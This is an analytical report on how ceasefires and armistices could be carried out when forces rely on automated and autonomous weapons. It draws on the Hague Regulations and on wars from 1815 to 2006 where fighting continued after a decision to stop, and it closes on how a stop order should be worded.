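# Implementing ceasefires and armistices with automated forces

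## What a ceasefire demands of an automated force

At 5.10 am on 11 November 1918, Germany and the Allies agreed an armistice that would stop the First World War on the Western Front at 11 am. The delay of nearly six hours gave the news time to reach the troops, but *The war that did not end at 11am on 11 November* (2018), an article on the British government's history blog, counts nearly 11,000 dead, missing and injured that day.

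A computer network can send a ceasefire order to an automated force in seconds, and a drone does not question it. But some of the drones now flying over Ukraine keep going toward their targets after losing their radio link, so the order cannot reach them.

In an automated force, weapons and command systems carry out much of the fighting without a human decision at each step. No two fully automated forces have yet fought a war, so claims about how to stop one are extrapolations from wars that people fought, from the partly automated war between Russia and Ukraine, and from the way the weapons work.

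### Ceasefire, armistice and peace treaty

A ceasefire is an agreement or order to stop fighting, temporarily or indefinitely, in one area or everywhere. Diplomats use the word loosely. The UN DPPA's *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), a handbook from the UN department that supports peace mediators, offers no single definition and treats truces and cessations of hostilities as varieties of the same thing. According to the handbook, an agreement is usually a written text that states its purpose, the date and time it starts, the area it covers, and the activities it prohibits and permits, and that provides some way to monitor compliance or at least settle disputes.

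Human commanders can deal with gaps in a ceasefire agreement as they arise. If the text does not cover a patrol on a certain road, for example, a captain can telephone to ask. An autonomous weapon will follow the instructions it already has, so the parties to a ceasefire between automated forces would have to settle more in advance.

An armistice is a formal agreement between belligerents to suspend hostilities, usually with terms on demarcation lines, withdrawal and supervision. *The Nature and Scope of the Armistice Agreement* (Levie, 1956) defines a general armistice as one that halts all hostilities between all the belligerents' forces, wherever they are, for a fixed or indefinite period. An armistice does not end the state of war. The US Supreme Court held this about the armistice of 1918, which initially ran for only 36 days and needed four renewals before the Treaty of Versailles.

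A peace treaty ends the state of war and settles its consequences. Grignon (2022), in *The “General Close of Military Operations” as the Benchmark*, observes that peace treaties have largely fallen out of use, that armistices seem obsolete since those of the 1950s in Korea and the Middle East, and that belligerents now mostly turn to ceasefires. Belligerents can sign a ceasefire and keep shooting, which is one reason Grignon judges whether a conflict is over by the facts on the ground rather than by any document.

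War can resume after either a ceasefire or an armistice, and commanders will want weapons that can stop fighting and later start again. Stopping and standing down are therefore separate steps. A force stands down when it stops and also lowers its readiness to resume. A force that has only stopped may still have every drone armed and charged.

### What the Hague Regulations require

According to Grignon, the Regulations annexed to *Hague Convention IV* (1907) still contain the only codified rules on the general cessation of fighting between armed forces. Articles 36 to 39 govern the making of an armistice, and Articles 40 and 41 deal with breaches.

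Under Article 36 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, an armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement. If the parties fix no duration, either may resume at any time, provided it warns the enemy within the time they agreed on. That warning may matter more for machines than it did for the armies of 1907. Soldiers usually need hours or days of visible preparation before they attack, but a large group of drones might need very little, so the notice period could be the only warning the other side gets. The warning requirement also means that attack software should not restart by itself when a clock runs out or a sensor trips, even though Article 40 lets a party resume at once in urgent cases after a serious violation.

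Article 37 of the Hague Regulations divides armistices into general ones, which suspend operations everywhere, and local ones, which bind only certain parts of the armies within a fixed radius. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that humanitarian law imposes no general duty to cease fire, though Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention calls for local pauses to collect the wounded whenever circumstances permit. A drone stores a fixed radius as a boundary on a map. It can keep to that boundary only as accurately as it can estimate its own position, and jamming of satellite signals makes that estimate uncertain.

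A local ceasefire can also serve as a trial. The UN DPPA says that it lets a party demonstrate effective command and control over its forces, and can help show whether a wider ceasefire is feasible. Such a trial might be more useful for an automated force than for a human army, because nobody has yet seen how an automated force responds to a stop order across a whole front.

The most relevant provision is Article 38, which requires the parties to notify the armistice "officially and in good time" to the competent authorities and to the troops. Hostilities stop immediately after the notification or on the date that the parties have fixed. The rule presupposes troops who can read an order and obey it, and it does not cover a weapon that has no receiver. On a natural reading, the duty stays with the state, which must reach any weapons that are still active or put them out of action by the time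 hostilities are due to stop.

Governments have disagreed before over whether a ceasefire begins at signature or on notice. The United States and Spain signed a protocol on 12 August 1898 that suspended hostilities upon signature but also told both governments to notify their commanders as soon as possible. Spain later maintained that the suspension began at signature, while the United States held that it began only when commanders in the field received notice. The validity of Manila's surrender depended on the answer. Levie blames the protocol's drafting for the dispute. In an automated force, thousands of weapons might receive notice at different moments, and the same dispute would arise many times over unless the text set an explicit hour.

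Under Article 39, the parties decide what contact they may have with the inhabitants of the war zone, and what contact the inhabitants of the two states may have with each other. Somebody also has to change the weapons' instructions to match these terms. For example, a drone programmed to treat all movement near the front as hostile has to be reprogrammed before villagers can go back to their fields.

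Later agreements filled in much that the Hague text left open. Levie's summary of the US Army's manual of the time includes a line of demarcation with a neutral zone, a list of prohibited acts and machinery for consultation. A neutral zone is a buffer zone, a strip between the two forces where the parties bar some or all weapons. If they bar military forces, it is a demilitarised zone. The list of prohibited acts matters because, under the modern rule as Levie states it, belligerents may do anything the terms do not specifically forbid. An agreement that bans attacks but does not mention reconnaissance flights or new targeting software therefore permits both.

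### Weapons with and without an operator

How hard it is to stop a weapon depends largely on what it still needs from a person after launch.

A remotely operated weapon has no crew aboard, and a distant human operator decides its attacks. The familiar example is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by live video. The version that trails an optical cable can strike up to 30 kilometres from the front line, according to allAfrica's *The Age of Robotic Warfare Has Arrived*, and jamming has no effect on it. This helps a ceasefire because the pilot can turn the drone away until shortly before impact.

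An automated weapon carries out some steps by itself, such as finding its way, after a person has chosen the target. Tomahawk cruise missiles, for example, have navigated since the 1980s by matching images of the ground below against stored ones. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute, gives this example.

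An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The nearest thing to a fielded example in the current war is the Russian drones and cruise missiles that, according to Ukrainian intelligence reports cited by AIN, can search for and choose their own targets. Governments have adopted no formal definition, but they use a similar informal one at the UN talks on such weapons in Geneva, according to researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. That definition leaves out decision-support systems, which are programs that help people decide what to strike. An automated force may depend heavily on these programs, and a stop order has to cover them too, because a program that keeps producing target lists during a ceasefire makes a mistaken strike more likely.

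Journalists use "autonomous" more loosely than negotiators do. allAfrica calls a July 2025 operation by Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade "fully autonomous", though it relied partly on FPV drones, which normally have pilots. Reports of what weapons can do without an operator therefore need careful reading, and they have also changed quickly. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI at scale by early June of that year. By September 2026, both armies had fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves in, according to the weapons specialist McAuliffe (2026) in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*. McAuliffe did not think fully autonomous drones dominated the battlefield yet, but considered a battlefield with hundreds or thousands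 of them plausible within a few years.

AIN also reports that Russian drones and missiles can lock on to a target automatically and continue toward it after they lose contact with the operator, which matters a great deal for ceasefires. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from the campaign for a treaty on these weapons, goes further and states that autonomous weapons are already in use on the battlefield in Ukraine. The campaign wants a ban on some of them and Ukrainian intelligence is reporting on an enemy, so both have reasons to stress the danger. Some such weapons have probably flown, but how many is unclear.

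Humans have kept control of the decision to strike longer than of any other step. CSIS's earlier study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found significant progress in partial autonomy, especially for aircraft, but human oversight remained critical in engagement decisions. Control also varies with the size of the weapon. According to an analysis that Inter Press Service published in March 2026, the move away from a human in the loop had begun for missiles and one-way attack drones, but not yet for combat aircraft, warships and larger fighting vehicles, although drone combat aircraft were moving into prototypes. The rules may also be loosening. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement that operators be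 able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

An army in 2026 uses weapons with different degrees of human control, so a ceasefire order affects them differently. Pilots put down their controls. Only some missiles can be recalled in flight. A drone that has locked onto a target and lost its link continues to the target.

### Four parts of the delay

A stop order is the command for a force to end offensive action, and the effective time is the agreed moment from which the parties forbid attacks. Delay can arise in four ways between the political decision to cease fire and the end of the fighting.

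The parties choose how long after signing the ceasefire will take effect. They may delay it to let notice spread or for other reasons. Levie records agreements that set different effective times for different areas.

The order then takes time to reach every unit. In 1918 the news spread around Europe within the hour, but orders took longer to get from a headquarters to the last outpost. HistoryNet's *The Armistice* reproduces the order that the Allied commander Ferdinand Foch sent his commanders, a single sentence giving the front, the date and the hour.

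Every unit then needs time to carry out the order. Soldiers have to break off fights, and anything in the air has to come down somewhere. A one-way attack drone cruising at 180 kilometres an hour takes five hours to reach a target 900 kilometres away. If nobody can recall it and the effective time is eleven in the morning, its owner must launch it by six. This is the last-launch time, the latest moment at which a weapon can leave and still arrive by the effective time. On the 1918 timetable, it would have come fifty minutes after the signing.

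Some danger remains because no message can reach certain weapons. Mines are an old example. Newer ones include drones that have lost their link and any "sleeping drones" without a working receiver. According to allAfrica, sleeping drones wait on the ground for hours until a target appears. Units or weapons that are still able and set to attack after the effective time are stragglers.

Let *t* be the time the order needs to reach a given unit or weapon and *c* the time that unit needs to comply. Fighting stops on schedule only if the interval the parties chose is at least as long as the largest value of *t* + *c* anywhere in the force. The average does not matter, because even if ninety-nine drones turn back within a minute, the hundredth can still kill people. If a weapon cannot receive the order, *t* has no upper limit, so no interval is long enough by itself. The weapon remains dangerous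 until it runs down, it hits something, or somebody clears it.

Machine speed means action and reaction in seconds or less, faster than people can review each step. It should shorten *t* the most, because a connected network can deliver one message to every weapon on it at nearly the same moment. Part of *c* should also shrink, since a drone that accepts the order can break off at once. A weapon's time in the air does not shrink, because it depends on distance and speed. A faster network removes one reason for a long interval, but governments may have others, such as a town they hope to take before the ceasefire starts.

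Levie thought in 1956 that the elaborate communications of a modern army had already made late and staggered starts to ceasefires unnecessary. This assumes that every weapon can still receive orders. Onboard guidance is attractive in Ukraine largely because jamming breaks the radio link. *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, covers AI that keeps a drone or missile on course and recognises targets under jamming. A weapon that can continue its attack without a radio link can also continue after its own side tries to recall it. A force of cable-guided drones with tired human pilots might therefore stop more cleanly than a far more advanced one.

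Speed could also do harm after the ceasefire begins. If both sides automate return fire (shooting back at the source of an attack), a single straggler's shot could set off an exchange of fire before any officer hears of it.

A ceasefire between automated forces therefore raises three questions. The first is whether the forces, including stragglers, can stop at the agreed hour and within the agreed lines. The second is whether anyone can verify that they have. Monitoring, which is observing whether the parties keep the terms, may be the easy part. Verification means establishing whether a side has met a specific obligation or committed a specific breach. Attribution means establishing who fired, and whether on orders, which is harder when there is no crew to question. The third question is whether a rival would trust the stand-down, even if every check found no violation, when a software command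 might send the force back into battle within minutes.

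## How earlier wars ended late

People operated every force described in this section, so any conclusion about automated forces drawn from these cases is extrapolation. The cases are still the best available evidence on why fighting continues after a decision to end it. Sometimes leaders picked a later hour than they needed to, news travelled slowly, aircraft were already on their way to their targets, or a government wanted one more gain before it stopped. Several wars ended late for more than one of these reasons.

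### The last morning on the Western Front

On 8 November 1918 the Allied commander Ferdinand Foch gave a German delegation 72 hours to accept his terms. Its leader, the politician Matthias Erzberger, begged him to stop the fighting that same day. Foch refused. He had already told his staff that he meant to pursue the retreating Germans to the last minute. In PBS's *Bloody Resolution to WWI Remembered on Veterans Day*, the historian Joseph Persico says that 11 am on 11 November was simply when the ultimatum ran out.

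Under the text in the U.S. Senate's *Armistice Agreements* (1919), fighting on land and in the air would cease six hours after the signing, which the delegates recorded as 5 am. That gave the same hour, 11 am. Fighting at sea would cease immediately. The agreement does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that warships had wireless sets and most infantry companies did not.

The news moved quickly at first but took much longer to cover the last few kilometres. According to an essay republished by the history website Bunk, the key terms went out by radio and telephone to army commands on both sides right after the signing. Persico writes on HistoryNet that a runner brought the news to the US 157th Brigade at 10.44, more than five and a half hours after the delegates signed. For that brigade, *t*, the time an order needs to arrive, was almost as long as the interval between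 the signing and the ceasefire.

Six hours was therefore not unreasonably long for the slowest units. But many of the deaths that morning were avoidable, because other units knew about the armistice and attacked anyway. Foch had ordered his armies on 9 November to keep up the pressure. General John Pershing, who commanded the American forces in France, then told his subordinates that the armistice would take effect at 11 and gave them no instructions for the hours before it, so they decided for themselves whether to attack. William Haan of the 32nd Division refused a subordinate's request to attack to straighten the line, because he did not want to throw away lives to tidy up a map. William Nicholson of the 157th Brigade ordered his men to keep fighting until 11. In the 81st Division, a regimental commander told his men to take cover, but his superiors overruled him with forty minutes left.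 The division reported 461 casualties that morning, 66 of them dead.

The best-known attack was on Stenay, a town on the Meuse that the Germans still held. William Wright, who commanded the 89th Division, wanted it partly because his men had gone a long time without proper baths and he expected to find some there. Persico counts 365 casualties in Wright's division in the final hours, including 61 dead, and attributes them to the capture of the town. The blog Roads to the Great War (2021) reports that the troops who took Stenay that morning suffered no casualties, and that the criticism of Wright concerned the river crossings of 10 and 11 November. Both accounts can be right, since the division may have lost few men in the town itself but many elsewhere in that morning's attack, including twenty killed by a single howitzer shell at Pouilly, on the way to Stenay.

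Armies counted their losses by the day, so nobody knows exactly how many men died after the signing. Persico's figure of 2,738 dead covers the whole of 11 November from midnight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 023* gives more than 3,000 deaths for the six hours between the signing and 11 am, but that looks like a total for the whole day. Persico's total for the day exceeds his average of 2,250 deaths a day on the Western Front. Including wounded and missing, he counts about 4,120 German casualties that day, 2,400 from the British Empire, 1,170 French and more than 3,500 American.

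The essay on Bunk adds that Foch's refusal on 8 November led to 6,750 deaths. That figure exactly equals three days of deaths at the average rate, so it is an estimate of the lives a three-day pause would have saved, not a count of the dead.

Soldiers' families complained to Congress, and a U.S. House subcommittee investigated. Its hearings were published as *War Expenditures* (1920). Oscar Bland, a Republican member, asked Pershing's chief of operations, Fox Conner, why the order had not told troops to stop as soon as possible. Conner conceded that such an order would not have endangered American forces, but maintained that it would have been a mistake. He also admitted that one American army had brought an attack forward from 11 to 10 November, partly to counter the idea among the troops that the armistice had already been signed.

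The subcommittee's draft report found that "needless slaughter" had taken place. Its Democratic member, Henry Flood, accused the Republicans of looking for something to criticise in the army, and after a long argument the chairman removed the finding in March 1920. The army had reported 268 Americans killed in action and 2,769 seriously wounded between midnight and 11 am. Persico argues that these figures omit the divisions serving with the British and French and conflict with reports from units in the field. He estimates at least 320 killed and more than 3,240 seriously wounded.

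The officers' defence had some basis. Pershing said that nobody could have known in advance whether the Germans would sign. The Anchorage Daily News' *Dead, wounded, missing in the final hours of World War I* (2018) lists fear that the enemy would not honour the armistice as one of the reasons, along with hatred, ambition and bad communications. The defence is much stronger for 9 and 10 November than for the hours after the signing.

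A US Navy railway gun crew timed its last shot to land just before the 1918 armistice took effect at 11 a.m. The crew fired a 14-inch shell at 10.57 and 30 seconds at a target more than 20 miles away. The shell could not be recalled, so the crew had to work out the latest time they could fire it.

An automated force with Pershing's order would probably have behaved like Nicholson's brigade along the entire front. The order allowed attacks until 11, and nothing would lead a machine that follows its orders exactly to hold back as Haan did. Faster communication would have allowed a shorter interval between the signing and the ceasefire, but Foch had already refused to stop the fighting earlier.

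### Stopping first on the Italian front

A week earlier, the Austro-Hungarian army had stopped fighting too soon. *Vittorio Veneto, Battle of* (Frizzera, 2015) describes how the army fought hard until late October, then gave way as reserve units refused orders. Its high command ordered a general retreat and sent a commission to ask the Italians for an armistice. The two sides met at the Villa Giusti, near Padua.

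The Allied draft promised the "immediate suspension of hostilities", and the Austro-Hungarian command seems to have read this literally despite some warning not to. Glaise-Horstenau (1930) reports in *The Armistice of Villa Giusti 1918* that on 1 November the Italian negotiator, Pietro Badoglio, told an Austrian delegate that the Italian staff were only beginning to consider when hostilities would stop. Headquarters received this information but paid it too little attention.

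At 1.20 am on 3 November the chief of the general staff, Arthur Arz von Straussenburg, telegraphed all his army commanders to end hostilities on land and in the air immediately. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, points out that nobody had yet signed the treaty. Emperor Karl, who wanted politicians to share the responsibility for the armistice, then told Arz to withdraw the order. The army group in Tyrol replied that it had already passed the order down and could not simply annul it. Boroević's army group had not yet distributed it, so for a time only part of the front had orders to stop.

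Around midday the headquarters learned that the Italians would not cease fire until 24 hours after the agreement. The delegates signed at 3 pm on 3 November, or at 3.20 pm according to Frizzera. The armistice took effect at 3 pm on 4 November, 37 hours and 40 minutes after Arz's telegram.

Badoglio said that his command needed 24 hours to inform its troops. The front was more than 300 kilometres long, which gives the claim some support, but Rauchensteiner finds it weak because six hours were enough in the Balkans, where conditions were at least as bad.

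Italy also had much to gain from the extra day. Under the terms the Senate printed, the Allied troops would halt on the line they had reached when hostilities ceased, and any Austro-Hungarian soldiers behind that line would become prisoners. Armed patrols pushed forward as far as they could. The Austro-Hungarian soldiers mostly let them pass and tried to explain that the armistice was already in force.

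The official Italian total was 436,675 prisoners, but Rauchensteiner notes that the count starts on 24 October and includes some 80,000 men captured before the surrender. Subtracting them leaves about 357,000, which fits both his figure of 360,000 for the final phase and his breakdown by nationality. Glaise-Horstenau, a former Austro-Hungarian staff officer, blames the early stop for at least 350,000 of the prisoners. His figure is right only if almost none of these men would have been captured otherwise, but the Austro-Hungarian army was already disintegrating, so some of them surely would have been.

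Historians disagree less about the blame than one might expect. Glaise-Horstenau accuses the Italians of greed but concedes that they were strictly within their rights. Rauchensteiner mainly blames the Austro-Hungarian high command for issuing its orders too early and failing to keep in contact with its own delegation. The article *Vae Victis! The Austro-Hungarian Armeeoberkommando and the Armistice of Villa Giusti* criticises both sides and warns that rushing out of a war can be as dangerous as rushing into one.

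An automated army might have suffered worse. Its weapons would have stopped firing along the whole front within seconds of the 1.20 am order, and Italian units could then have driven past them. Some of the human soldiers, despite the order, fought their way out when the Italians tried to capture them. A fast network would also have let the emperor withdraw the order quickly, provided that every weapon received both messages and treated the later one as binding. But before he sent the telegram, Arz needed to know when the Italians would stop, and no network could have supplied that information.

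### Slow news in 1815

British and American delegates signed the Treaty of Ghent, which would end the War of 1812, on 24 December 1814. Fifteen days later, on 8 January 1815, British troops attacked Andrew Jackson's lines outside New Orleans. They lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured, while the Americans lost fewer than a hundred.

The War of 1812 was legally still on during the Battle of New Orleans on 8 January 1815, although people often describe the battle as fought after the war was over. Even the introduction to the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)* places it after "the official peace". Under Article 1 of the treaty, hostilities would cease only once both parties had ratified it. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 16 February, and The London Gazette, the British government's official journal, gives 17 February as the day the two governments exchanged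 ratifications, 40 days after the battle. The British went on to capture Fort Bowyer, near Mobile, in February.

The cause was still slow news. The treaty had to cross the Atlantic by ship in winter and reached Washington only in mid-February. The Senate approved it within days. If a telegraph cable had linked London and Washington, both governments could plausibly have ratified the treaty before 8 January and sent word to New Orleans, though a rider or boat would still have needed time to get there.

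The negotiators knew about slow news and planned for it at sea. Article 2 told both governments to send stop orders immediately after ratification. It also set a period for each sea area, after which each side had to give back any ship it captured. The length depended on how far the news had to travel:

| Sea area | Days after ratification | Date in 1815 |
|---|---|---|
| North American coast, and the Atlantic as far east as 36° West | 12 | 1 March |
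| Rest of the North Atlantic, the Channel, the Gulf of Mexico, the West Indies | 30 | 19 March |
| North Sea, Baltic, Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
| South Atlantic as far as the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
| Rest of the world south of the equator | 90 | 18 May |
| Everywhere else | 120 | 17 June |

The treaty gave each region its own deadline so that the whole war did not have to wait for the most distant ship. This was an early answer to the problem of finding the largest *t* in a force. The treaty settled only who kept a captured ship, and did not forbid captains to fight before the deadline. When the American frigate *Constitution* captured two British warships near Madeira on 20 February, three days after the exchange of ratifications, most of the 30-day period for those waters remained. The periods also left little time for the governments' paperwork. The British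 proclamation explaining them appeared in the Gazette on 25 March, after the first two had expired.

The scheme failed in distant waters. On 30 June 1815 the American sloop *Peacock* met the *Nautilus*, a small warship of the East India Company, in the Sunda Strait between Java and Sumatra. The British commander called across that the two countries were at peace. The American captain, Lewis Warrington, suspected a trick and demanded that the *Nautilus* lower its flag. When its commander refused, the *Peacock* opened fire and killed several of his crew. The fight took place 133 days after the exchange of ratifications, well past the 90 days allowed for those waters. Warrington had heard about the peace from the enemy and had no way to check the claim. An autonomous weapon cut off from its own command would face the same problem. It could go on fighting long after the war if it ignored every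 stop message from the enemy, but obeying those messages would let the enemy disable it with a false one.

### Manila's missing cable

By 1898 telegraph cables ran under the oceans, but a commander could still lose contact if one was cut. Commodore George Dewey destroyed the Spanish squadron in Manila Bay on 1 May. When the Spanish authorities refused to let him use the cable to Hong Kong, he had it cut. After that, boats had to carry messages between his ships and Hong Kong for him to communicate with Washington.

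Officials in Washington signed the protocol suspending the war with Spain late in the afternoon of 12 August, when it was already early morning on the 13th in Manila. The American attack on the city began about four hours later, and the Spanish garrison surrendered the same day. American and Spanish commanders had privately arranged much of the fighting in advance, partly to keep Filipino revolutionaries out of the city, but some soldiers on both sides still died. News of the protocol reached Manila on 16 August, and the delay led to a later dispute over when the suspension had begun.

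A working cable might well have stopped the attack, since four hours was enough for a telegram, though little time would have remained to tell every unit. This is the clearest case in which faster communication would have helped. The cable was not working because of a wartime decision, and armies still cut or jam each other's communications for good military reasons. By doing so, they can lose the means of stopping their own weapons.

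### Submarines out of contact

Germany's submarines in May 1945 most resembled autonomous weapons of all the forces in these cases. Each crew hunted alone, chose its own targets and spent long periods under water, where it could receive little or nothing from headquarters.

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had succeeded Hitler as head of state, ordered his submarines on 4 May to stop fighting and return to base. The next day *U-853* torpedoed the coal ship *Black Point* off Rhode Island and killed twelve men. American warships had sunk the submarine by the following morning, killing all 55 of its crew, and it is not known whether the captain had received the order.

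Late on 7 May 1945, after German officers had signed the general surrender at Reims, *U-2336* sank two freighters, *Avondale Park* and *Sneland I*, off the east coast of Scotland, killing nine people. The surrender would not take effect until just before midnight on 8 May, but Dönitz had ordered U-boats to stop attacking three days before the sinkings. The captain, Emil Klusmeier, said he had not received that order, which may be true and is hard to disprove.

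If Klusmeier's account is right, better radio would probably have saved at least the two ships off Scotland. Otherwise, a machine that obeyed the order would have saved them. An investigator would have to know which messages the submarine received to tell which explanation is right. Investigators would face the same uncertainty about a drone that kept attacking after a ceasefire, unless its side had kept a reliable record of the messages the drone received.

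Some stragglers at sea also did no harm. The crew of *U-977* surfaced off Argentina and surrendered on 17 August 1945, more than three months after Germany's surrender. They knew that the war was over and had chosen to cross the Atlantic instead of surrendering in Europe.

### Aircraft already over Japan

Japan's government decided on 14 August 1945 to accept the Allied terms. Before dawn the next day, the American carrier fleet off Japan launched its first strike of the day with about a hundred aircraft, and a second wave of about seventy followed. Shortly after half past six, the fleet's commander, Admiral William Halsey, received an order to suspend air attacks.

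When the American fleet recalled its aircraft on 15 August 1945, the second wave was approaching the Japanese coast. Its pilots heard the recall, dropped their bombs in the sea and returned to their ships. The first wave had already reached its targets. Near Tokyo, Japanese fighters attacked six aircraft from the carrier *Yorktown*, and four American pilots died. By most accounts the group had already heard about the surrender and was on its way back. The Japanese pilots had probably not heard, because Emperor Hirohito did not announce the surrender by radio until noon.

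Faster messages between Washington, Tokyo and the fleet could have kept both waves on deck. Once aircraft are in the air, a recall can stop them only if it reaches them in time to act on it, as it did for the second wave. A missile without a receiver cannot be recalled after launch. The *Yorktown* pilots' case also shows that a side can stop on time and still lose people because the other side's forces have not yet received their own order.

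Some of the day's violence came from men who knew the war was over. That evening, hours after the broadcast, Japanese soldiers executed Fred Hockley, a British naval pilot they had captured in the morning. Vice Admiral Matome Ugaki heard the emperor and then took off with a small group of dive bombers for a last suicide attack. None is known to have hit a ship. A machine that carried out its stop order would have done neither, which is probably the best argument from 1945 that automation could reduce ceasefire violations.

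### The Third Army in 1973

In the war of October 1973, Egypt and Israel learned of the ceasefire in good time. On 22 October the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 338, which called on them to cease fire within 12 hours, a deadline that fell at 6.52 pm local time. By then Israeli forces had crossed to the west bank of the Suez Canal and threatened to cut off Egypt's Third Army, most of which was on the east bank, but they had not yet surrounded it.

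In the two days after the ceasefire deadline, Israeli armour cut the last main road between Cairo and Suez and reached the coast south of the city, trapping tens of thousands of Egyptian soldiers. Israel said Egyptian units had broken the ceasefire first while trying to escape, and Egypt accused Israel of using the ceasefire as cover for an offensive. Shooting by Egyptian troops may well have given Israeli commanders a reason to resume fighting, but it does not explain why they advanced so far.

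American diplomacy made the delay easier. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger stopped in Israel on 22 October on his way home from Moscow, where he had negotiated the ceasefire. According to the American record, he told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Washington would not protest violently if something happened during the night while he was flying. He probably meant to give Israel a few hours, but the Israelis took much longer.

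On 23 October the Security Council passed a second resolution, which urged both sides to return to the positions they had held when the ceasefire took effect. Nobody could establish where those positions were, because no UN observers had been there at 6.52 pm to record them. The Soviet Union then suggested that it might send troops on its own, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide on the night of 24 October. The fighting largely died down after a third resolution on 25 October, about three days after the ceasefire was supposed to begin.

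An automated army that followed orders would also have continued past 6.52 pm if its government had told it to, and it could have completed the encirclement sooner. Automation might have helped by logging the position of every vehicle, which would have left a record of the line at the deadline, although Egypt would have had little reason to trust an Israeli log.

### The last three days in Lebanon

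Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah stopped fighting at 8 am on 14 August 2006, the hour the UN had announced. Most of the damage came before that deadline.

The Security Council adopted its ceasefire resolution on the evening of 11 August, just over two days before the fighting was due to stop. In the same period Israel widened its ground offensive and lost more than thirty soldiers. It also fired cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets and bombs that scatter many small bomblets, across southern Lebanon. At the end of August the UN's head of humanitarian affairs, Jan Egeland, said that 90 per cent of the cluster strikes had come in the last 72 hours of the war, when both sides knew that a resolution was coming. Human Rights Watch later estimated that Israel had scattered as many as 4.6 million bomblets during the war, in at least 962 strikes. Many did not explode on landing,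 and they killed and injured people for years after the ceasefire.

The Israeli army said that it had used the weapons lawfully against military targets, and its legal branch closed an investigation in 2007 without charges. The UN's 90 per cent is a field estimate made soon after the war, but even a much lower share would mean that the rate of fire rose sharply as the end approached. Hezbollah also fired a very large number of rockets into Israel on 13 August, the last full day of the war.

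The leaders knew when the fighting was due to end and their forces stopped on time, so a faster network or weapons that responded more reliably to commands would not have changed this. Automation could have made the last days worse, because a force that needs fewer people to load, aim and fire can use up more of its ammunition before a deadline.

### The cases compared

In the table, "faster communication" means that the order instantly reaches every unit that can receive it. "Obedient machines" means forces that carry out the orders they have and do nothing else.

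| Case | Delay | Main cause | Would faster communication have removed it? | Would obedient machines have removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Front, November 1918 | About 6 hours after signing | Foch's deadline, and an order that let attacks continue until 11 am | Partly: it would have allowed a shorter interval | No: attacks until 11 were within orders |
| Italian front, November 1918 | 37 hours 40 minutes between one side's stop order and the agreed hour | Austria-Hungary stopped before the parties had agreed the hour, and Italy insisted on 24 hours | Partly: Italy would have lost its stated reason | No: the early stop might have been more complete |
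| New Orleans, January 1815 | Battle 15 days after signing, 40 days before ratification | Slow ships, and a treaty that took effect only on ratification | Probably | No |
| Sunda Strait, June 1815 | 133 days after ratification | Captain had no word from his own side and did not believe the enemy | Yes | No |
| Manila, August 1898 | Attack about 4 hours after signing, news 3 days later | Cut cable | Probably | No |
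| German submarines, May 1945 | Up to 3 days after Dönitz's order | Order not received, or ignored | Probably, if not received | Yes, if ignored |
| Carrier aircraft over Japan, August 1945 | Hours | Aircraft already over their targets, and Japanese pilots not yet told | Mostly, if the order had come before launch | No |
| Egypt and Israel, October 1973 | About 3 days after the deadline | Israel's wish to complete the encirclement, with Egyptian breaches as a reason or pretext | No | No |
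| Lebanon, August 2006 | None after the deadline, but heavier fire in the 72 hours before it | Decision to keep attacking until the last moment | No | No |

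## Writing the stop order: what must stop, and when

Orders permitted much of the killing at the end of past wars, so the wording of a stop order can matter as much as how fast it arrives, especially when machines will follow it literally. Nobody has yet written a stop order for a fully automated force. The nearest examples are the truces of 2025 and 2026 in the wars between Israel and Iran, India and Pakistan, and Russia and Ukraine. People gave the launch orders in those wars, so any conclusion about automated forces drawn from these truces is extrapolation.

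### What the order forbids

If belligerents may do anything an armistice does not forbid, as Levie held, a stop order needs a complete list of prohibited acts. But *Key Concepts Ceasefire Verification and Monitoring*, by PILPG, a group of lawyers who advise parties to peace talks, observes that the parties usually favour narrow agreements covering only certain forms of military action. The model clauses in PILPG's *Peace Agreement Draft Language Guide* leave blanks for the parties to define terms such as "weapons" and "heavy military equipment". Drones make those definitions harder to write. A quadcopter that carries only a camera can later be fitted with a grenade, and a truck that launches a hundred drones may not look like heavy equipment.

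The main candidates for the list of prohibited acts are strikes, reconnaissance flights, jamming, mine-laying by drone, cyber operations, and movement and resupply. Guidance specific to drones is recent. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, identifies the challenges that drones pose to ceasefires and offers options to mediators, negotiators and monitoring bodies.

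When the parties forbid strikes, they have to decide whether a strike happens at launch or at impact. If the text bans only launches after noon, a missile launched at 11.55 may lawfully land at 12.05. If it bans only impacts, a side may launch armed drones after noon and keep them circling, ready to attack the moment the ceasefire fails. A careful order bans both launches and impacts, and gives a time for each.

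When a truce forbids strikes on only one kind of target, a single word can change its scope. After Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin spoke by telephone on 18 March 2025, the White House announced a pause in strikes on "energy and infrastructure", while the Kremlin's account mentioned only "energy infrastructure". Only the American wording would have protected railways, ports and bridges.

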